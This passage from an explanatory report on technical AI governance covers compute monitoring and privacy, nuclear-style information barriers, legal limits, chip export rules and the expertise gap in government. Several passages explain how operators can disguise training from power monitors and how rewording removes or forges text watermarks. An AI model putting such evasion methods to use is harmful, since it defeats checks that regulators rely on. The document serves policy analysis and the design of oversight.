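The simplest way to protect privacy is not to monitor most computers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of the advanced chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, so a rule with that threshold would not affect individuals or university laboratories. But President Biden's 2023 order also set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because much smaller models of that kind might help someone design a weapon. A run of that size costs about $140,000, which many laboratories can afford, so regulators have to monitor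 more people as small models become more dangerous.

Regulators can also use information that cloud companies already have. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Egan and Heim, recommends using it for identity checks on large customers. A company could report each customer's monthly total of chip-hours without the daily record. Monthly totals hide individual jobs, but they also hide the patterns that distinguish training from inference. A total for a whole site still reveals a customer's usage if that customer rents the entire site.

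A sealed monitor could analyse its readings internally and send out only a yes or no. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a single bit showing compliance could greatly reduce the potential for surveillance, if the technology proves feasible and secure. However, a monitor that answers every five minutes sends about 105,000 answers a year, enough to show when each training run started, paused and finished. A monthly answer reveals much less but could leave a violation unnoticed for weeks. The verifier cannot check the readings behind an alarm to see whether it was false. When hidden training is rare, most alarms are false, so innocent operators might face a more intrusive inspection.

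An operator can keep its own records and prove a particular fact when asked, instead of being watched. The hospital could use an enclave or a cryptographic proof to show that its fine-tuning stayed below a threshold, without showing anyone the data. Such a proof covers only the work that the operator declares, so the verifier still needs a way to find undeclared work. Providing the proof is also not entirely voluntary if refusing leads to an inspection.

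Deleting records limits what a thief or a later government can find. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need and to delete it when they no longer need it. But once the records are deleted, investigators can't re-examine them after an incident or with a better classifier. Deletion is also hard to verify, because nobody can prove that no other copy exists. Shavit's neutral cluster reduces this problem by having no permanent storage.

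Joint control can prevent anyone from reading the records alone. Suppose a monitor encrypts its records with the key 7. It picks a random slope, say 2, and draws the line y = 7 + 2x. It gives the operator the point (1, 9), the verifier the point (2, 11), and a third party the point (3, 13). Many lines pass through any one of these points, so one holder can't work out the key. Any two holders can draw the line and find the key at x = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic with remainders, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key. The operator can't block every investigation, because the verifier and the third party can open the records without its consent. But this also means the operator has to trust at least one of them.

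### Information barriers in nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Radiation from a container can confirm that it holds a warhead, but a full measurement would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design. An information barrier is equipment that takes the measurement and shows the inspector only the agreed result.

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. A detector measured the radiation from a closed container. A computer behind the barrier then checked agreed properties, such as whether the container held weapons-grade plutonium and whether the mass exceeded a minimum. The inspector saw only red or green lights. The three parties never put these inspections into practice.

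Both sides have to trust the equipment. The host worries that it will secretly record the measurement, and the inspector worries that it will show a green light whatever it measures. They can build several identical sets and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. The host keeps the set that measured the warhead, in case it retained any secrets. They can also test the equipment on material whose properties both already know.

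The same arrangement could work for a power meter or a probe with a classifier sealed inside. However, Sastry and colleagues point out that many nuclear inspections rely on matching radiation to the precise properties of uranium and plutonium, and chips emit nothing comparable. Training has typical patterns of power use, but an operator can disguise them at a cost. A green light from a sealed classifier is therefore much weaker evidence than one from a plutonium detector.

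AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Sastry and colleagues note that access to nuclear weapon designs has often not been enough to build a weapon, whereas anyone with a model's weights can skip the expensive training. An inspector who confirms that a state has dismantled a warhead knows it has one fewer, but can't tell from a model's deletion in one data centre whether copies exist elsewhere.

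Another idea from arms control, "cryptographic escrow", may transfer better. Sastry and colleagues cite a proposal for North Korea to hand over an encrypted list of its nuclear sites at the start and reveal the entries in stages. North Korea could not alter the list later, and its rivals would not learn every location at once. A government could do the same with a list of its data centres, though the encryption would not show whether the list was complete.

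Such arrangements also take time to negotiate. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years from the first American proposal for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, to the speech that began serious discussions. The IAEA's statute took another three years to negotiate and one more to come into force.

### Legal limits

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable government searches. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, expects courts to treat records of computing use differently from a customer's data. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that callers had no right to privacy in the numbers they dialled, because they had given those numbers to the telephone company. By the same reasoning, chip-hours and payment details are probably unprotected. Lu thinks encrypted training data probably is protected, since the customer has deliberately hidden it.

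The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) has since strengthened the argument for protecting data held by technology companies. Police had obtained Google's location records for phones near a robbed credit union, and the Court held that this was a search. Mondaq's *The Fourth Amendment Moves To The Cloud* reports that the vote was 6–3 and that the reasoning could extend to other information in the cloud. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) interprets the decision as a two-part test of whether the data is highly sensitive and whether the person shared it so that the company could see or use it.

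Under that test, chip-hours still look unprotected, because a cloud company needs them to calculate the bill. The hospital's patient records look well protected, since the hospital stored them in the cloud without wanting the cloud company to read them. But the case was about police and a person's movements, and courts may treat the regulation of companies differently. They already let officials inspect some closely regulated businesses, such as mines and firearms dealers, without a warrant. The Supreme Court has not added AI data centres to that group.

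It also matters whether a law requires cloud companies to search for information or only to report what they already know. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a company that searches customers' files for its own reasons, but it may if the company is acting for the government. Several courts have accepted evidence from companies that chose to search for child-abuse images, because the law required them only to report what they found. Lu thinks a US Commerce Department proposal of January 2024 would have been safe under the Fourth Amendment for the same reason, since it would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers' training of certain large models when they knew about it, but not to search for it.

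Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell services designed so that even their own staff can't read the customer's data. A duty to inspect that data could force them to write code that gives them access. Lu argues that this would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because writing code can be a form of expression. This argument is less certain than the one about searches. The FBI raised the same question in 2016, when it wanted Apple to write software to unlock a suspect's iPhone, but it got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question. Some scholars also argue that purely functional code is not speech.

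EU law protects personal data even when no search has taken place. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect personal data for a stated purpose, take no more than they need and keep it no longer than necessary. It usually wouldn't cover readings from a site's power meter, because they don't relate to an identifiable person. It does cover the names of a customer's owners and many of the questions people type into a chatbot. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made telecommunications companies keep records of nearly everyone's communications, because it went beyond what was strictly necessary. A rule covering a few very large customers would be much easier to defend than one that logged every query. Ansari adds that sending such data between the EU and the United States creates further legal difficulties.

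Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It mainly protects against theft and misuse, and doesn't generally let a company refuse a regulator's lawful demand. The regulator must then protect what it receives. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can count as property. A government that publishes them after promising confidentiality may therefore have to pay compensation, although this would not make a leaked model architecture secret again.

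### Objections and replies

Monitoring equipment can stay in place after the laws governing it change. A government might install monitors to find dangerous training runs, and a later government might use them to identify who is training models that criticise it. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge the concern that a threshold that is high today could eventually cover much of the industry as companies use more computing power. They recommend yearly reviews, public reports, limits on what regulators may request, and opportunities to challenge decisions in court.

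Those safeguards depend on independent courts and legislatures, so they offer little protection under an authoritarian government. Physical limits are more dependable. A meter built to take two readings a second can't capture anyone's questions, even if the government orders it. Monitoring software on a chip is riskier because an update could expand what it collects.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects more broadly to chips that examine computations for malicious use, calling the mechanism at least "a government-mandated security vulnerability" and at worst a backdoor through which the government could watch everything the chips do. It also warns that the mechanism could drive AI use into an underground market. The argument is persuasive against chips that inspect content, but weak against billing records or a meter outside the building.

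The ability to switch chips off remotely would make a break-in more dangerous, because a hacker could stop the hospital's work as well as spy on it. Monitoring doesn't require an off switch, but once chips have to report regularly, disabling those that fail to report is a fairly small step. Foster's planned licensing law would go in that direction.

Monitoring also creates records worth stealing. Spreading them among many cloud companies limits the damage from any one theft, but someone must combine the records to detect a training run split among those companies. Regulators could combine only the records of customers above a certain size, though a developer could then split its run into even smaller pieces. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could also make it harder for American cloud companies to sell abroad, including to foreign governments. If those customers moved to countries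 with less monitoring, the verifier could no longer monitor them.

### What each interest allows

The table matches each interest with monitoring that largely respects it, and shows what the verifier has to give up.

| Interest | Monitoring that largely respects it | What the verifier gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Users' personal data | Billing records, site power meters, chip telemetry | Direct checks on training data and on how people use the model |
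| Customer's trade secrets | Monthly totals, infrequent yes-or-no results | Prompt detection, and the evidence needed to judge an alarm |
| Developer's weights and methods | Slow site meters, hashes checked in a neutral cluster | The clearer signal from fast probes on individual chips |
| State secrets | Staged disclosure of sites, jointly inspected equipment | Assurance about sites that the state has not declared or opened |

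Personal data is the easiest to protect, because a verifier can often detect large-scale training without knowing anything about the people in the data. A developer's methods are harder to protect without weakening detection. A verifier can learn less about them by giving up fast probes and relying on a site meter, but in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations the best disguise then hid 13 per cent of training runs for a whole day. A neutral cluster could make up for some of this missed detection by checking declared runs, but nobody has yet built one that rival governments trust.

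State secrets are the hardest to reconcile with monitoring. Sastry and colleagues think that rival states would probably find current methods of monitoring workloads unacceptably intrusive, and that even a visit to count chips might expose other secrets. Governments could exempt military data centres from an agreement, but a government could then train forbidden models there.

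## What expertise the work needs and who has it

Technical governance research draws on several branches of engineering, and a specialist in one can make elementary mistakes in another. For example, the program Kimpson and colleagues built to detect hidden training from power readings uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. Lawyers and machine-learning engineers would not normally know this method.

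| Question | Main skills | A mistake these skills help to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| What can an outsider learn about a model? | Machine learning, statistics | Reporting that a model has lost dangerous knowledge when brief fine-tuning would bring it back |
| Can outsiders test a model without copying it? | Machine learning, computer security | Offering two harmless-looking API features that together reveal part of the weights |
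| Where are the chips? | Networking, hardware security | Trusting a prompt reply that someone signed with a stolen key |
| What are the chips computing? | Chip hardware, signal processing, statistics | Buying a meter too slow to show the training cycle |
| Can an operator prove what it computed? | Cryptography, machine learning | Accepting a valid proof of a score on questions the developer knew in advance |

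The work in every row also needs someone with security expertise, because the party under inspection may try to defeat the method. Rahman and Tajdari learned how badly a disguise could mislead their classifier only by testing disguises themselves.

### The chip export rule of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule applied only to chips that could both perform at least 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, as eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* explains. The rule covered Nvidia's A100, which met both limits.

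A company could therefore avoid the rule by keeping a chip below either limit. Nvidia kept the A100's basic design and lowered the speed of its links to 400 gigabytes a second. The result, the A800, was on sale in China within about a month, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). The sales were legal. Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls* reported that Nvidia said the chip met the government's "clear test" and that customers couldn't program it to exceed the limit.

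Slowing the links between chips slows training by a smaller proportion. In the measurements that Kimpson and colleagues used, chips spend 20 to 45 per cent of each training step exchanging results. If all that traffic ran over links a third slower, the exchange would take one and a half times as long, and the whole step would take 10 to 23 per cent longer. A buyer could make up the lost speed with more chips.

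The Bureau came to a similar view. In October 2023 it issued a new rule that ignored link speed and restricted a data-centre chip if

TPP ≥ 4,800, or TPP ≥ 1,600 and TPP / A ≥ 5.92.

TPP, or total processing performance, is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. A is the chip's area in square millimetres, so TPP / A measures the density of its computing power. The A100 has a TPP of 624 × 8 = 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.04. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) points out that the density limit is just below this figure.

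The density test is meant to stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several weaker ones. If Nvidia cut an A100 in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well below the 4,800 limit, but its density would still be 6.04, so the rule would restrict it. The broader criteria also covered some chips that nobody would use to train a frontier model. The think tank CSET checked more than 100 chips against the new criteria and found that powerful gaming chips now needed an expedited licence for China.

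Nvidia had about a year to sell the modified chips. DeepSeek later reported training V3 on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips.

80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, a 2026 career guide, argues that governments need more people who understand the technology, and uses remote access to restricted chips as an example. It notes that politicians mostly agree on stopping companies from using these chips through the cloud. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to do so in January 2026, but it is difficult to write rules that achieve this aim.

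But the Bureau of Industry and Security did have technical advice in 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says that it consulted its technical advisory committees before issuing the first rule, but that national security required it to act quickly. It expected some unintended effects and asked for public comments so that it could correct them. The comments exposed the loophole and a basic fault in the rule, which counted "operations" without defining them. The Bureau then worked closely with one of the committees on a clearer definition.

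A lack of time may therefore explain the loophole just as well as a lack of expertise. The second rule also contains an error. In its reply to one comment, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it kept the limit on transfer rates, but the new text of the control has no such limit, and the Bureau confirms in a separate summary that it removed the limit.

### Watermarking

Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared rules in the EU, the United States and China with the techniques needed to carry them out. Chinese rules from 2022 required companies that generate or edit content with AI to mark it. President Biden's 2023 order was more cautious, asking officials to support the development of ways to label such content, including watermarks. The EU's AI Act requires marks, but they have to be robust only as far as is technically feasible. Their poster on the same research warns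 that people can easily remove or fake current watermarks, depending on the type of content.

In one well-known design for watermarking text, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half. It then slightly raises the logits of the green tokens, so the model chooses them more often. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens in a text. In 200 tokens of human writing, about 100 will be green by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. A watermarked reply of the same length might have 140, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

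Now suppose someone rewords the reply and leaves only a quarter of the pairs of neighbouring tokens unchanged. Those 50 pairs still yield about 35 green tokens, but the other 150 yield about 75, as they would in any text. The total is about 110, and about 9 per cent of human texts would score at least as high, so a teacher or a platform could not act on the result. Someone who works out enough of the green lists can also write a fake that the detector will attribute to the company's model.

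Bucknall raises the more basic question of what the watermark is for. A fragile mark may be good enough to help honest companies label their output, but not to catch propagandists, who can reword the text or use a model that adds no mark. Reuel and colleagues found that detecting unmarked AI content was difficult for every type of media. An engineer can measure how often a mark survives rewording, but legislators have to decide which aim they are pursuing before anyone can say whether that rate is acceptable.

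Bucknall's account of the enthusiasm for watermarking is one participant's recollection. The cautious wording of the American and European texts suggests that at least some of their drafters knew the technique was unproven.

### Doing research, judging it and explaining it

These tasks need different depths of knowledge. A researcher designing a detector like Kimpson and colleagues' has to know signal processing and understand training well enough to invent ways of disguising it. An official deciding whether to buy the detector needs to ask whether its false-alarm rate, which comes from simulations, would hold at a real data centre, but doesn't need to be able to build one. An adviser briefing a minister can leave out the sonar method, but has to explain that most alarms will be false if hidden training is rare.

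80,000 Hours similarly says that technical governance research needs many of the same skills as AI safety research, while a bachelor's degree in computer science is often highly valued in Washington policy jobs. For many of those policy jobs, explaining technical ideas clearly matters more than working at the research frontier. Several experts told 80,000 Hours that acting as a "bridge" between technical and policy people was one of the most useful skills.

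Modest knowledge is riskiest in people who judge research. Reuel and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 groundings. Engineers at the US aviation regulator did not fully understand the flight-control software later implicated in the crashes, and it was wrongly classed as low-risk and so escaped closer scrutiny. These officials were engineers, so a general technical background was not enough. A shortage of resources and pressure from industry also played a part.

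The chip rule needed both kinds of knowledge. A careful reader with no engineering background could have seen that a chip could avoid a two-condition test by failing either condition. Only someone with experience of training large models would have known that slower links between chips would do little harm to training. An official with modest technical knowledge can do useful work on such a rule, but needs to know when to call in a specialist.

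### Evidence of a shortage

Neither the 2024 paper nor 80,000 Hours establishes the common claim that most people who research AI governance lack technical expertise. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that there is "little empirical evidence" on how prepared governments are to govern AI. Their main evidence is that less than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, while over 65 per cent joined companies and more than 25 per cent stayed in academia. These figures come from a 2017 source, which predates all the government institutes that now test models. They also leave out people without doctorates and don't show how many of the academics study governance.

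80,000 Hours says there are far more open roles than people qualified to fill them, but gives no numbers. It exists to steer people into careers like these, so its view of demand may be well informed but not impartial. It would be better to test a sample of governance researchers, for instance by asking them to find the flaws in an evaluation report.

Staffing records are firmer evidence, though they cover officials, not researchers. The EU AI Office had trouble filling its most important scientific posts. Euronews (2025) reported that in May 2025 the office was still looking for a lead scientific adviser, about half a year after advertising the job. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office still had no head for its AI safety unit that September, and blamed low pay, slow procedures and pressure to balance nationalities.

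The AI Office's staff has grown since then. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) puts it at 125 in late 2025, against a target of 140. The European Commission later told a member of the European Parliament that the Office employs more than 140 people. More than 40 of them work in the safety unit, and most of those have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice had asked for 100 people in that unit. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the EU was adding an enforcement team.

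The British and American institutes recruited senior people faster. Within three months of its founding, the UK institute had hired staff with a combined 50 years of technical experience at frontier AI companies, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces*. The US institute hired Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, about as quickly. The UK institute's part in the sandbagging and unlearning experiments shows that a government body can do original research in this field.

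*Regulating AI Agents* also compares annual base pay, converted to US dollars.

| Employer | Senior technical roles | Policy and legal roles |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 | $49,000–101,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 | Not given |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000–422,000, some above $724,000 | $199,000–290,000 |

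The EU pays lawyers about as much as the UK institute does but pays technical staff much less, because it uses the same scale for both, while the UK institute pays extra for technical skill. The comparison is rough because the company figures come from salary-sharing websites and leave out stock, and the jobs are in different cities. EU officials also pay no national income tax on their salaries, so the gap in take-home pay is probably smaller than the gap in the table.

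Evaluators need computing power as well as expertise, because without it they can't fine-tune a model to uncover hidden capabilities. The UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers, while the AI Act gives no clear guidance on how the AI Office should get the computing power for its evaluations.

This evidence supports only the claim that public bodies struggle to compete for senior technical staff, and that the EU has done worse than Britain. It doesn't show how much most governance researchers know, and a field can work well even if some people in it can't train a model. Some questions are also hard for experts. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) reports that armed forces worry about their lack of AI expertise, but also that technical researchers struggle as much as policymakers to say when a system needs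 closer oversight.

### What technical expertise leaves out

Engineers often know little about law and institutions. In one study cited in *Regulating AI Agents*, experts tried to sort 106 uses of AI into the risk categories of the EU's AI Act and could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of them. It is unclear, for example, whether an AI agent that trains a company's own employees counts as part of a vocational training institution, and knowing how the agent works doesn't help answer that. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) finds a similar weakness among technical governance researchers, who have not yet built tests for the AI systems that people already use in foreign-policy work. Designing such a test requires knowing how diplomats would use the answers.

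A more serious charge is that technical fixes can take the place of political decisions. The AI Act requires developers to look for bias in their data, but people disagree about what fairness requires. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 50 in the first group and 20 in the second are qualified. A perfectly accurate screening program would select only those 70 people, treating equally qualified applicants alike but selecting the two groups at different rates. To make the rates equal, the program would have to reject qualified people or select unqualified ones. An engineer can build either version, and will in effect set the policy if nobody else does.

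Reuel and colleagues reject the idea that technology alone can solve such problems, and describe technical work as serving political and social approaches. That is the right principle, but it leaves open whose politics the work will serve. One requirement in their survey that current techniques can't fully meet is a Chinese rule that recommendation systems must promote "mainstream values". Research that made full compliance possible would make censorship more effective.

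Experts who have worked for AI companies may share those companies' outlook. The UK and US institutes made hiring such people a performance target, according to the Centre for Future Generations. The committee writing technical standards for the AI Act draws most of its members from industry, and academics and campaigners often lack the money to take part. Reuel and colleagues consider this arrangement fairly harmless when companies and regulators want the same thing, such as devices that work together. It is riskier when the standards decide what companies must do.

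A regulator that avoids former employees of AI companies would also lose expertise. Few others have trained a frontier model, and a former employee may know which of a company's claims to doubt. The regulator can reduce the risk of relying on them by having them work alongside people from universities and other industries, and by making conflicts of interest public, as with outside evaluators.

### Remedies in use

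Fellowships are the best-known way for technical people to enter government. TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service run programmes that help participants get American policy jobs. Reuel and colleagues and 80,000 Hours recommend fellowships, but neither gives figures for how many fellows stay in government or what difference they make. 80,000 Hours also recommends a six-day, full-time course in AI governance from the training organisation BlueDot Impact. Some people who took it now work at RAND, the US government's CAISI and frontier companies, but the course is selective, so some of them might have got those jobs anyway.

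Governments can also get help from outside experts without hiring them. Academics can advise officials part-time or spend a sabbatical in government, though Reuel and colleagues warn that this may slow their progress towards a permanent post. The EU's AI Act set up a scientific panel that can alert the AI Office to serious risks. Independent experts chaired the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, and more than a thousand participants contributed over nine months. By early 2026, 24 developers had signed the Code, but Meta had not. Despite this expertise, the Code left companies to decide which safety measures are "appropriate".

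*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* favours giving the work to private bodies, partly because slow hiring and fixed pay scales can keep experts out of government. But it acknowledges that recruitment is not only a problem for governments. Reuel and colleagues likewise found that few outside organisations were equipped to evaluate models. If private and public bodies recruit from the same small group, moving the work from one to the other would not increase the number of experts.

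Mixed teams fill the gaps on both sides. The European Commission says its AI Office employs technologists, lawyers, policy specialists and economists. For a rule like the one on chips, an engineer could work out how a manufacturer might redesign its product, and a lawyer could check whether the rule would still cover it. The 2023 version needed both kinds of expertise because it depends partly on a chip's density and partly on whether the seller has "designed or marketed" it for data centres.

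Countries without large AI companies have fewer experts to recruit. AI Safety Asia trains civil servants in the basics, and the Global Center on AI Governance, which opened in South Africa in 2024, does research that has contributed to policy across Africa. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) argues that these countries need their own university research centres, fellowships and think tanks as well as training programmes.
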